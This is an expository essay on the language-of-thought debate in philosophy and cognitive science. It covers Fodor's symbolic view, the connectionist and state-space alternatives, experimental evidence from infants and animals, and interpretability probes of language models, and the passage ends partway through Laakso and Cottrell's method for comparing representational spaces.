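# The Language-of-Thought Debate: Structured Representations, State Spaces and the Interpretation of Neural Networks

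## What the dispute is about

The language-of-thought debate is a dispute in philosophy and cognitive science over the form thoughts take in the mind. On one view, to think that whales are mammals is to have something like a sentence in one's head, with one part that stands for whales and another that stands for mammals. The same parts can appear in other thoughts. Philosophers call this system of recombinable representations a language of thought (LoT), or Mentalese. On the rival view, which is modeled on neural networks, a thought is a pattern of activity across many simple units and a memory is a set of connection strengths between them, and neither has to resemble a sentence.

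The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* credits William of Ockham with the first systematic treatment of a mental language, around 1323. The idea's modern form dates from 1975, when the American philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Language of Thought*. In the 1980s a movement called connectionism began to model the mind with neural networks, and its supporters have argued with defenders of the language of thought ever since. Large language models have given both sides something new to argue about. They are neural networks that do well at language, logic and computer code, which had seemed to require symbols, and researchers can record and edit everything that goes on inside them.

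### Content and format

A mental representation is a state inside a thinker that stands for something, usually something outside the thinker. What it stands for is its content. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes content from the vehicle, which is the physical state that carries it, and from the format, which concerns the kinds of processing that a vehicle makes possible. In an example from Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, coloured paper, binary code on a drive and a pattern of neural firing can all represent the face of Ursula von der Leyen. Some representations suit a given purpose better than others, so a photograph is more useful for picking her out of a crowd, while a verbal description is more useful for drawing attention to one small feature.

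Maps and sentences show the difference more clearly. If a cartographer moves a mountain five kilometres north on a map, its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis change automatically. If someone changes the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "the peak is 20 km north of the river", no other sentence changes until somebody works out the consequences. However, sentences have the advantage that they can leave details open. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" doesn't specify the number or shape of the lakes, while a map cannot easily leave these out.

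Researchers can't observe a representation's format directly in behaviour, so they infer it from patterns of success and failure. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss female baboons, who track rank both between and within families. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed that they represent the troop in something like a tree diagram, where moving one animal changes all her relations to the others at once. A language-like format could also represent these ranks, but then it would be puzzling that baboons show so little of its power in other tasks.

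### Beliefs in use and beliefs in storage

Most of the argument concerns beliefs and memories. Belief, like hope and fear, is a propositional attitude, a state directed at a proposition such as that it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is occurrent on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind, and only dispositional the rest of the time. On the usual view, a representation of the belief stays in memory until something calls it up. A theory of format therefore has to describe both the occurrent thought and whatever is stored, and their formats may differ.

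Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Memory is unlikely to hold a separate entry for each of these beliefs. The common view is that only the first is explicit, meaning that the mind contains a representation with that content. The others are tacit, meaning that the person could quickly derive them from the representations already there. Quickness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between a tacit belief and a consequence that the person has simply never drawn.

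Daniel Dennett raised a harder case. A programmer said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for playing against the program, but nothing in the code stated that instruction or anything that quickly implied it. Fodor replied by distinguishing the representations a system manipulates from the rules by which it manipulates them. The rules can be built into the machinery without being stated explicitly. Only a belief that takes part in causing a decision has to be explicit.

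Dispositionalists hold the more radical view that believing something just is being disposed to act and react in the right ways, whatever the internal mechanism. On this view, the format of internal representations has little to do with belief. Most parties to the LoT dispute assume that such representations exist and have some format.

### Units, weights and state spaces

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a numerical activity level, and each connection has a numerical weight, which may be negative. A unit's input is the sum of the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. If two units with activities 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the third receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Usually a further step squeezes the total into a fixed range or sets it to zero below some threshold. Training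 adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are correct.

The activities of all the units in a network, listed in order, form a vector. Three units with activities 0.6, 0 and 0.9 give the vector (0.6, 0, 0.9). These numbers are also the coordinates of a point in the network's state space, which has one axis for each unit. Nobody can picture the state space of a network with 5,000 units, but distance and direction are as well defined there as in ordinary three-dimensional space.

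On the state-space view, the position of the whole pattern of activity carries meaning, and patterns that lie close together tend to mean similar things. Such representations are typically distributed, meaning that each is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives an early example, NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce written English. Analysis showed that it represented consonants and vowels by two characteristic patterns of activity, each running across all the units between input and output, with no single unit dedicated to either.

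Neural networks have a counterpart to the difference between Harry's passing thought and his standing opinion. The activity vector changes from moment to moment with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training and store whatever the network has learned, even when it is idle. Because the network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, it is far from obvious that any one belief has its own location in them.

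### The same parts in a different arrangement

Fodor's case for a language of thought starts from two abilities of thinkers, systematicity and productivity. Systematicity means that being able to think some thoughts comes with being able to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Productivity means that there seems to be no limit in principle to the number of different thoughts a person could have, since whoever can think of John's daughter can also think of John's daughter's daughter, and of hers. Fodor argued from these abilities that mental representations are compositional, which means that the meaning of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged.

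A map that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river, so systematicity alone does not establish that mental representations are sentences. It does seem to require representations with parts that can change places. An imaginary creature without such representations might have one detector that enters state alpha when P is true, and a separate detector that enters state beta when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta have nothing in common internally, although what they represent overlaps. A mind made up entirely of such states might be able to think that John loves Mary but unable to think that Mary loves John.

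Vectors can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a network with two units encodes cats as (1,2) and dogs as (3,1), and encodes a sentence by adding the vectors for its words. We can leave out the verb because it adds the same vector each time.

- "Cats chase dogs": (1,2) + (3,1) = (4,3)
- "Dogs chase cats": (3,1) + (1,2) = (4,3)

Both sentences have the same sum, (4,3). The sum contains the parts, in a sense, but not who chases whom, and no later processing can recover that from (4,3) alone. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, raise this as an objection to the idea that networks represent things simply by adding concept vectors. The same problem arises wherever order matters, as with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

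A sentence has roles, such as subject and object, and fillers, the items that occupy them. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the problem of recording which filler goes with which role, or which attribute with which object. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give a visual example: a network that registers only red, green, apple and pear cannot tell a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear. They trace the point to the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt, who made it in 1961.

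One remedy is a conjunctive code, with a vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. This distinguishes the two sentences, but the problem with alpha and beta returns, because nothing the network has learned about cats as subjects carries over to cats as objects. The code also needs a separate vector for each noun in each role, so 10,000 nouns in only two roles need 20,000 vectors. To account for systematicity, a vector format has to mark the role while keeping the filler recognisable. Paul Smolensky's tensor products are the best-known attempt to do this.

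### Two theses under one name

Whether a network that solved the binding problem would have a language of thought depends on which thesis the phrase stands for. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*. The representational thesis is that thoughts have roughly the kind of structure that sentences have. At a minimum, a representation of Biden combines with a representation of being president to make the thought that Biden is president, and the first can be used again in the thought that Biden is from Delaware. The computational thesis adds that thinking is the manipulation of these representations as symbols, as in a conventional computer program. On this thesis, the smallest items that have meaning are also the smallest items that the processing operates on.

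Fodor's 1975 book combined the representational thesis with the computational thesis to form the classical LoT. Chalmers accepts the first and rejects the second. In most neural networks, the processing takes place among individual units, and a single unit generally doesn't represent anything in particular, so the computation happens at a lower level than meaning. Larger patterns across the units may still have structure.

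Defenders of the classical view often answer that a network of this kind merely implements a symbol system, as a chip implements a program. Chalmers thinks this is wrong, or at best misleading. To implement a symbolic algorithm, a network would have to run a finer-grained version of it with the same inputs and outputs. He thinks networks do much of what they do by operating on whole patterns in ways that have no counterpart in any symbolic algorithm. His main evidence is the success of deep learning, which is good evidence that capable systems need not be classical but bears only indirectly on how humans think.

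Chalmers also regards the representational thesis as hard to deny, but he may be too quick here. People plainly judge that Biden is president and can form other judgments about him. But one can dispute that judging involves *combining* an inner item for Biden with an inner item for being president. A state-space theorist can accept that people have this ability and deny that it works by combination, and settling that disagreement requires examining the internal mechanism.

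### Finding information and showing that it is used

Researchers have two main ways of looking inside artificial networks. One is to train a probe, a simple model, often just a weighted sum, that predicts some property from a network's internal activity, such as whether a word is the subject of its sentence. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activity contains that information in an accessible form. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and produced a long list of what network activity contains.

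In a causal intervention, researchers edit a neural network's internal activity to see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In a language model's internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

The intervention is still necessary when a probe succeeds, because the probe's success only shows what researchers can extract from the network. The network may carry that information without ever using it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that probes can reach high accuracy on properties that a network does not need for its task.

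In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, a small study of small language models, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave a model five worked examples of a task, such as putting a word in capitals, followed by a new word to treat in the same way. A probe applied to the model's activity at the last example identified which of eight tasks the model was doing with 100% accuracy. Yet when they replaced that activity with activity from a different task, the model never switched tasks, whichever of its 28 layers they edited. Erasing the activity, which they tested at one middle layer, did not make the model's answers worse. The model switched tasks only when they replaced the activity across all the examples at once, and then in up to 96% of trials for the most favourable pair of tasks.

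The information was evidently spread over many positions, and the model didn't depend on any single one. Even the wholesale replacement failed for most pairs of tasks, and the average success rate over all 56 pairs was about 17%. Cheng and Zhang suspect that the model encodes the form of the expected answer more than the task. Transfer was zero between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added, although the operation is the same. If Cheng and Zhang are right, the probe detected a real difference in the model's activity, but that difference was wrongly described.

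## The case for a language of thought

### Fodor's argument from psychology

Fodor began in 1975 with the psychology of his day, whose best theories treated mental processes as computations. He argued that a computation needs a system of representations to operate on, and that this system must be able to express the problem, the intermediate steps and the result. Anyone who accepts the theories should therefore accept that the mind has an inner code.

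Fodor had three kinds of theory in mind. In theories of choice, an agent compares possible actions by their likely consequences, so it has to represent actions it never takes and consequences that never happen. In theories of concept learning, a person who sees which cards belong to a category forms hypotheses about the rule, such as "blue or square", and checks them against further cards. The learner must be able to express these hypotheses before finding out which is right. For perception, Fodor drew on Hermann von Helmholtz's 1867 proposal that the brain uses unconscious inference to estimate shapes and distances from the light on the retina. Babies and animals choose, learn and perceive without speaking, so Fodor concluded that the code could not be English or any other spoken language.

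The argument from learning implies that nobody can learn a basic concept, which many people found hard to accept. If learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it, the learner must already be able to state the correct hypothesis. Fodor came to hold that most concepts we express with a single word are innate.

The strength of arguments of this kind depends on what rival theories are available. There were few in 1975, but connectionists later offered theories of computation without any obvious inner sentences. Some psychological theories also need representations but not sentences in particular. For example, Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats navigate with mental maps. The usual reason for preferring sentences is that they can be combined using logical words such as "not" and "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believing that unless Plácido Domingo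 sings, a concert will be called off or Gustavo Dudamel will conduct. The negation of a map is not a map, and neither is "this map or that one", so it is hard to see how someone who thought only in maps could have that belief.

### Belief as a relation to an inner sentence

Fodor also used the inner code to say what a belief is. On his account, a person believes that p if and only if

there is a mental representation S such that the person believes* S, and S means that p.

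The starred verb names a relation between a thinker and an inner sentence. The relation is believing when the sentence serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action. Philosophers often say that a sentence with this role is in the "belief box", though the phrase doesn't refer to a place in the brain. The same sentence can also be in the "desire box". If Mary has "there is orange juice in the refrigerator" in her belief box and wants a drink, she walks to the refrigerator. If she has it only in her desire box, she may go to the shop.

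Thinking is then a causal sequence of such sentences. Someone who has "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" in the belief box comes to have "Moby Dick is a mammal" there too. The mechanism can do this without understanding what whales are, by detecting that the two sentences have the forms "Fs are Gs" and "a is an F" and producing the matching sentence of the form "a is a G". Computers work this way, and much of the appeal of the classical LoT is that it shows how a physical mechanism that responds only to the form of its symbols could move reliably from truths to truths.

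The account also handles a standard puzzle about belief. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Fodor can explain this by saying that she has two inner names for him. A mechanism that responds to form will treat sentences with different names differently, even if the names refer to the same person.

Philosophers such as Frege and Russell had already held that the proposition a person believes has parts. Fodor made the stronger claim that the mental event has parts too. When someone intends to do both P and Q, their inner sentence contains the same sentence they would have if they intended only P. Neural networks seemed to lack such parts, and Fodor made this the centre of his case against them.

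### The dilemma for neural networks

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionists must either leave a basic fact about thought unexplained or accept the classical theory.

1. Thought is systematic.
2. In a classical system, the representation of John's loving Mary contains symbols for John, loving and Mary, and the processing responds to their arrangement. A system that can build this representation already has everything it needs to build the one for Mary's loving John.
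3. A network may be able to represent both of these, but it may just as well be able to represent only one. Nothing about being a network rules that out.
4. So if thinkers were merely networks, their systematicity would be a lucky result of how each one was wired, when in fact it holds for all of them.
5. A designer could build a network whose states do have constituents and whose processing respects them. But such a network would implement a classical system, and the classical theory would be the correct account of its psychology.

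Their example for the third step was a network with one unit labelled "A and B", linked to units labelled "A" and "B". Activity in the first unit excites the other two, which looks like inferring A from "A and B". But the labels are only for the reader. The first unit has no part that stands for A, and if someone cuts its link to the "A" unit, it still represents "A and B" but the network can no longer infer A. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this to learning a language from a phrase book, where a traveller, unlike a native speaker, can know how to say one sentence without knowing how to say a closely related one.

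The second step is less secure than it looks because, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued, a classical system need not be systematic either. A programmer could write a grammar that allows the symbol for John only as a subject. The resulting system would manipulate structured symbols but be unable to think that Mary loves John. To rule this out, classicists have to add an assumption about which grammar the mind has, and connectionists may then reasonably ask to add assumptions about architecture or training.

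The fifth step assumes that usable structure requires classical constituents. Chalmers denies this, and Smolensky offered tensor products as a counterexample. The third step leaves open how often trained networks are systematic in practice, which is a question for experiment. Even so, Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation is fair. Showing that some network behaves systematically does not meet it, because they had already granted that some networks would.

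### Six marks of a language of thought

For a long time the debate was mainly about what thought must be like. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) drew on experiments instead. They looked for language-like representations where these seemed least likely: in vision, in infants and animals, and in adults' snap judgments. They mostly set aside systematicity and productivity and listed six properties by which to recognise a language of thought.

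- Discrete constituents. The word "square" can drop out of "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a pink square, the part that shows the colour is also the part that shows the shape.
- Role-filler independence. The symbol for John is the same whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
- Predicate-argument structure. The system applies a predicate to something to make a representation that is true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
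- Logical operators. There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity. The representations are available for inference automatically, without any help from spoken language.
- Abstract content. A symbol can stand for a bottle without standing for any particular shape or colour of bottle.

An LoT need not have all six properties. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the properties cluster, so that finding some of them in a mental system makes the others more likely. Their view is more modest than Fodor's. They do not hold that most concepts are innate, and they accept that minds also use images, maps and associations. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their survey with a large set of commentaries, and they replied in *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023).

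### Learning what a "wudsy" is

One of their main exhibits is a study of concept learning by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016). Adults learned invented words from examples of what the words did and did not apply to. A "wudsy", for instance, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The experimenters then wrote several learning programs, each with a different stock of basic symbols, and compared their learning with people's. Programs of this type are called probabilistic LoTs. Such a program treats each expression it can build as a hypothesis h about the word's meaning and rates it in the light of the examples d by Bayes' rule:

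P(h | d) ∝ P(h) × P(d | h)

Here P(h) is higher for simpler expressions, and P(d | h) is higher for expressions that fit the examples.

Programs that only compared new objects with remembered ones matched people's behavior poorly. Those that built everything from a single connective, such as "not both", did better, and those with a full set ("and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if") did better still. The best also had quantifiers, such as "all" and "some". Adding a more powerful kind of quantifier brought no improvement, so expressive power alone does not explain the ranking.

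This is good evidence that a symbolic description captures what adults find easy and hard to learn, but weaker evidence about what happens inside their minds. In their commentary, Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy pointed out that neural networks can acquire the same learning biases without containing an LoT. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agreed that a model's success does not show that the mind shares its format, and said their case rests on the behavioural experiments.

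### Objects in view

Several of those experiments concern object files, the temporary records that the visual system creates for objects and updates as they move. In one design, two objects each briefly display something, such as a picture of an apple. The displays vanish, the objects move, and a target appears on one of them. People identify the target faster if it matches what that object displayed before. Gordon and Irwin found that this benefit remains when the target is the word "apple" instead of the picture, but that there is no benefit when the display and target are merely associated, like bread and butter. The file apparently records that the object was an apple, not just how it looked.

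Other experiments test whether an object file has separable parts. People forget whether a book was open or closed independently of whether they forget its colour, and they sometimes remember a feature correctly but assign it to the wrong object. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take these swaps as evidence of role-filler independence, because the same representation of a feature can apparently attach to either object.

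Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery objected that this makes role-filler independence too easy to find. The reply was that the swaps matter because they happen after the visual system has bound the features together. The results could also have counted against role-filler independence. If an object's features were stored as a unit, as vision scientists once thought, they should fade together.

The philosopher Ned Block objected that all this evidence concerns working memory, and that perception itself is pictorial. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answered that the same files also support plainly visual effects such as apparent motion. Their disagreement matters little to a debate about thought and memory, because Block grants that working memory puts what remains of perception into a more language-like form.

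### Logic without language

Logic is the hardest property to find outside language. The usual test is the disjunctive syllogism: A or B, not A, therefore B. In Mody and Carey's 2016 task, an experimenter hides one sticker in one of two cups and another in one of two other cups, then shows that a cup in the first pair is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair only might.

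The task is useful because different ways of thinking produce different scores. Someone who avoids the empty cup and guesses among the other three will pick the certain cup a third of the time. Someone who imagines one location for each sticker, and treats both as equally good, will pick it half the time. Someone who completes the syllogism should always pick it.

Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose the cup that was certain to hold a reward on nearly every trial of a modified version of the task. Susan Carey, who helped design the task, reports in her commentary that children aged two and a half choose that cup exactly half the time. At three, 80% of children still choose it half the time, and the rest always choose it. Chimpanzees also choose it half the time. She concludes that the children and the chimpanzees imagine single possibilities and do not represent "or" at all.

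Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suspect that the children can reason but that the task overloads their memory. They cite a 2023 study by Alderete and Xu, in which three-year-olds chose between a gumball machine that might produce the gumball they wanted and one that was certain to. With less to remember, they chose correctly about 90% of the time. This result supports the memory explanation, but it is not evidence that the children have a symbol for "or", because they only had to distinguish "might" from "must" and did not have to eliminate an option.

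Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed 12-month-old infants a snake and a ball, which then disappeared behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, without revealing which, and the snake then came out from behind the screen. The infants looked longer if the cup later turned out not to hold the ball. When the snake appeared, their pupils widened and their eyes moved to the cup, as adults' do when they work out the answer.

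Carey thinks that object files explain all of this. An infant who keeps one file for each object can match the snake to its file when it reappears, which leaves the ball's file. This doesn't require "or" or "not". She also points out that 15-month-olds fail an easier task with only two cups. Half the time, they choose the cup they have just seen is empty. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that if matching files produces these eye movements in infants, it presumably produces them in adults too, and adults can certainly complete the syllogism. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't refute Carey's explanation, since adults may well have both methods. Both sides say that the question is open. Of the six properties, logical operators have the weakest support outside language.

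### Human thinkers as a poor fit

The psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that even adult humans do not think as the hypothesis predicts. He expects that if thoughts had discrete constituents, concepts like "odd number" and "triangle" would have sharp edges, but people treat them as fuzzy and dependent on context. He also points out that children who cannot read fail to count the words in a spoken sentence. He cites an experiment on role-filler independence in which people had to discover that a category depended on who was acting on whom. About 40% failed in the time allowed, and those who succeeded did better with typical agents than with unusual ones. On logical operators, he notes that children under about five have great trouble with categories that follow simple rules, and that adults do better when the features in a rule are easy to name.

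Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person could represent agents well and still fail to guess that an experimenter is sorting by agent. The dependence on easily named features is more troubling, because it suggests that some of the logic comes from natural language. Lupyan adds that the "wudsy" study tested only adults, a limitation the original paper acknowledges.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute mistakes in reasoning to how the mind acquires and protects beliefs, not to the format of the beliefs. Their best evidence comes from adults who judge whether a conclusion is believable. People are slower to reject "penguins fly" when it follows validly, as in "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly," than when it does not, although validity is irrelevant to the question. This sensitivity to logic persists when they have to hold other material in memory, so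 adults seem to register logical form automatically. Lupyan could still say that years of speaking and schooling made it automatic.

### A useful model or a testable theory

Other critics doubt that the hypothesis is definite enough to be right or wrong. Adina Roskies and Colin Allen called it "wrong, but sometimes useful", after the statistician George Box's remark about models. They pointed out that a program can predict behaviour by applying Bayes' rule, although few people think the brain works through the formula. They also argued that the six properties would count too many systems as an LoT. On Anne Treisman's theory of attention, the visual system keeps separate maps of colours, shapes and other features, and attention combines the features at one location. Roskies and Allen thought these maps would qualify, which would leave the label with very little meaning. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues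 replied that the maps have none of the six properties. For example, two separate maps are not constituents of one representation, and a map of particular colours is not abstract.

David Pereplyotchik asked what would refute the hypothesis, and whether it would count against clustering if musical thought had only half the properties. Attah and Machery counted at most four of the six properties in any of the systems discussed, and found those four in object files. The count also depends partly on definitions. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually define predicate-argument structure so that it requires discrete constituents and role-filler independence, so when they find the first property, they automatically find the other two.

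McGrath, Russin, Pavlick and Feiman asked whether the six properties are symptoms of an LoT or constitute one. If they are symptoms, defenders need to say what mechanism produces them. If they constitute an LoT, a neural network that showed them would have an LoT and would not be a rival to the hypothesis. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues said they were undecided but were working on the assumption that the properties are symptoms. Their claims about particular systems are testable, as the experiments on object files show, but their general claim is much less testable because nobody has said how much clustering to expect if the hypothesis is false. It is therefore hard to tell whether the amount they found supports it.

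Chalmers, in the commentary that introduced his distinction between the representational and computational theses, credited the survey with supporting only the representational thesis. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied that most of the properties in their survey concern how representations combine in thought, and that combining them is a kind of computation. This is true, but it is a weaker claim than the classical LoT. They allow that finer-grained processing may underlie the symbols, so their view is compatible with a brain or artificial network that is not classical at every level.

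### Why memory might need symbols

C. R. Gallistel, a psychologist who studies animal learning, and Adam King make a different argument in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). They start from the fact that animals compute with information picked up at different times. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then heads straight home, so it has to keep a running total of its movements. If it goes 3 metres east and later 4 metres north, the total is (3, 4), and home is 5 metres away. After each movement, the ant's brain must read the old total, add to it and store the result. Gallistel and King conclude that brains, like computers, must have a memory that holds symbols which other processes can write and read.

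Ronald Planer, in a commentary on the 2023 survey, gives their other favourite example. Western scrub jays hide food in thousands of places and remember where each item is, what it is, when they hid it and whether another bird was watching. They combine this information flexibly when deciding what to retrieve. Combinable symbols would let them do this with few resources. Fourteen binary digits can give each of 10,000 hiding places its own label, whereas a code with one unit per place needs 10,000 units. Likewise, a procedure for adding removes the need for a million-entry table listing the sum of every pair of numbers up to 1,000.

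Most neuroscientists think the brain stores what it learns by changing the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. Gallistel argues that a synapse's strength can't serve as a symbol, because it depends on several aspects of experience at once, such as how often two events were paired and how much time separated them, and none of these can be recovered from it. Similarly, knowing that the product of two numbers is 12 doesn't tell you what the numbers are. A synapse also affects only the signals that pass through it, so no other process can read its value and add it to another. He therefore expects memory to be found inside neurons, in molecules such as RNA, since cells already have machinery for writing and reading them.

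There are good objections. A network can return a stored pattern in response to a cue even though none of its weights means anything by itself, so the argument rules out single synapses as symbols but not a population of synapses as a memory. The argument from economy counts against giving each hiding place its own unit, but a distributed pattern over 14 units is as compact as 14 binary digits. A network with feedback connections can also hold a running total in its activity, although that would not help a jay that has to remember for months. Direct evidence for synaptic memory came in 2014, when Nabavi and colleagues removed a learned fear in rats by weakening the relevant synapses and restored it by strengthening them. Defenders of molecular memory can reply that the synapses gave access to the memory without containing it, but the result at least fits the standard view without extra assumptions.

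The best evidence on Gallistel's side comes from the cerebellum. In 2014 Johansson, Hesslow and colleagues reported that a type of neuron there, the Purkinje cell, can learn to pause its firing a particular time after a stimulus begins. They stimulated the cell's input fibres directly and uniformly, so the timing did not seem to come from the rest of the circuit. Something inside the cell appears to store a duration. In 2018 David Glanzman's group found that RNA from trained sea slugs made the reflexes of untrained ones more sensitive, but a general increase in sensitivity is very different from memory of a fact.

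Hessameddin Akhlaghpour argued in 2022 that RNA and the molecules that act on it could in principle carry out any computation. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call the paper "stunning" in a note to their reply, but it doesn't show that neurons compute this way. No one has yet identified a code in which neurons would write a remembered quantity, or a mechanism by which the firing of other neurons would read it back. Samuel Gershman suggested a compromise in 2023, in which molecules inside neurons store a model of how the world produces what the animal senses, and synapses store what the animal needs to draw quick conclusions from it. Even if Gallistel is right about the molecules, a readable memory would only give an LoT somewhere to keep its symbols. Researchers would still have to show that those symbols combine into sentences as Fodor thought.

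## The case for state spaces

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland disagreed with Fodor and Gallistel, who both argued that a thinking system needs symbols. From about 1986 he studied artificial neural networks as models of the brain and concluded that the geometry of a state space could explain most of what Fodor used inner sentences to explain.

### Thinking as movement through a space

Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation Churchland supervised, illustrates the theory in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) with a network that learns to classify faces as male or female. Each face produces a point in the network's state space. After training, male faces fall in one region and female faces in another. Typical faces lie near the middle of their region, exaggerated ones at the far ends, and ambiguous ones near the border.

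For Churchland, a concept is a region of state space where the points for many examples cluster, and similarity of meaning is closeness in that space. Together, the regions form a sort of map of how things resemble and differ from one another.

Inference is movement through the space. The connections between one layer of units and the next map each point in the first layer's space to a point in the second's, and if some connections loop back, the activity can move from region to region over time. A network that receives a picture of a half-hidden face may end up in nearly the same state the whole face would have produced. Churchland called this vector completion. He thought people do much the same when they jump to the best explanation of what they see, as when someone sees a tail behind the sofa and thinks of the cat.

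Learning reshapes the space by adjusting the network's weights, so that the points representing faces that call for the same answer move closer together and away from those that call for a different one. A new concept is a new region, so the learner doesn't have to be able to state the concept beforehand, whereas Fodor's account of learning required this. Shea (2003) developed Churchland's theory further in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* and considered its treatment of learning its most striking feature.

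Brown thinks the theory applies to language models with only minor changes. People often say these models can't really reason because reasoning follows logical rules from sentence to sentence. In Brown's view, people who say this are assuming the picture of thought that Churchland rejected.

### Resemblance, new cases and damage

People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is. We would expect this if a concept is a region of state space with a centre and edges, but not if it is a definition that things either meet or fail. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, mention two other findings that fit the state-space theory. People largely agree about which things are similar, and they recognise a word faster just after a related one, such as "nurse" after "doctor". If meanings are positions in the space, the first word has already brought the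 activity close to the second word's position.

The evidence from typical examples is weaker than it appears. People also rate some numbers as better examples of odd numbers than others, although they know that oddness isn't a matter of degree. Shea argued that even where people organise a concept around typical examples, this does not determine what the concept means.

State spaces need almost no extra mechanism to generalise. A new face that shares features with familiar faces occupies a point near theirs and gets a similar response. The same mechanism can also make a network place a whale among the fish, because they look alike, until further training moves it.

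State spaces also explain why damage often worsens a network's performance gradually. Suppose the patterns for two concepts differ by 0.5 on each of 100 units. The distance between them is √(100 × 0.25) = 5. If ten units fail, the distance falls to √(90 × 0.25), or about 4.74, and the concepts are still easy to tell apart. After similar damage, a computer that stored each concept at its own address would lose some concepts completely and keep the rest intact. It could prevent this by storing spare copies, which a distributed network doesn't need.

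These successes mostly concern single concepts, and Fodor's strongest arguments were about combining concepts. Shea admitted that his version of the theory did not extend to conceptual thought and did not show that networks are fully compositional.

### The problem of comparing minds

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore attacked the theory on different grounds in 1992. Churchland had said that two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space. Fodor and Lepore replied that two people have the same space only if their spaces have the same dimensions and those dimensions mean the same thing in both. Determining whether two dimensions mean the same thing requires an account of sameness of meaning, which the notion of similarity was meant to replace.

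*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) gives the example of two people, one who thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and one who has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara, and the theory does not settle whether their concepts of Nebraska are still similar. People differ in many ways like this, and their brains also differ in the number and wiring of their neurons.

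If the objection succeeds, Churchland can no longer explain communication by saying that speaker and listener have similar thoughts. He would even have trouble saying that someone kept the same concept of Nebraska after a geography lesson.

### Distances without shared axes

Laakso and Cottrell, a philosopher and a computer scientist at Churchland's university, replied that the axes don't have to match. If closeness carries meaning, one can compare two spaces by asking whether the same things are close together in both. Their method has three steps:

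1. Give both networks the same items and record the pattern of activity that each item produces.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of patterns.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means that the distances rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose that one network has two units, another has three, and they respond to three colours as follows.

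| Colour | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (16, 2, 0) |
| Orange | (3, 4) | (8, 2, 6) |
| Yellow | (6, 8) | (0, 2, 12) |

In the two-unit network, red is 5 from orange and 10 from yellow, and orange is 5 from yellow. In the three-unit network, the corresponding distances are 10, 20 and 10. Each is exactly double, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though the coordinates look nothing alike and no unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other. Rotating, shifting or reflecting a space leaves its distances unchanged, and changing its overall scale doesn't affect the correlation.

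Laakso and Cottrell then tried the method on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with readings of its light at different wavelengths. They presented the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three encoded the readings as decimals, as binary digits, or as smooth bumps of activity across several units. The fourth used the sample's number in the list, which carried some information about colour because the list was sorted by colour.

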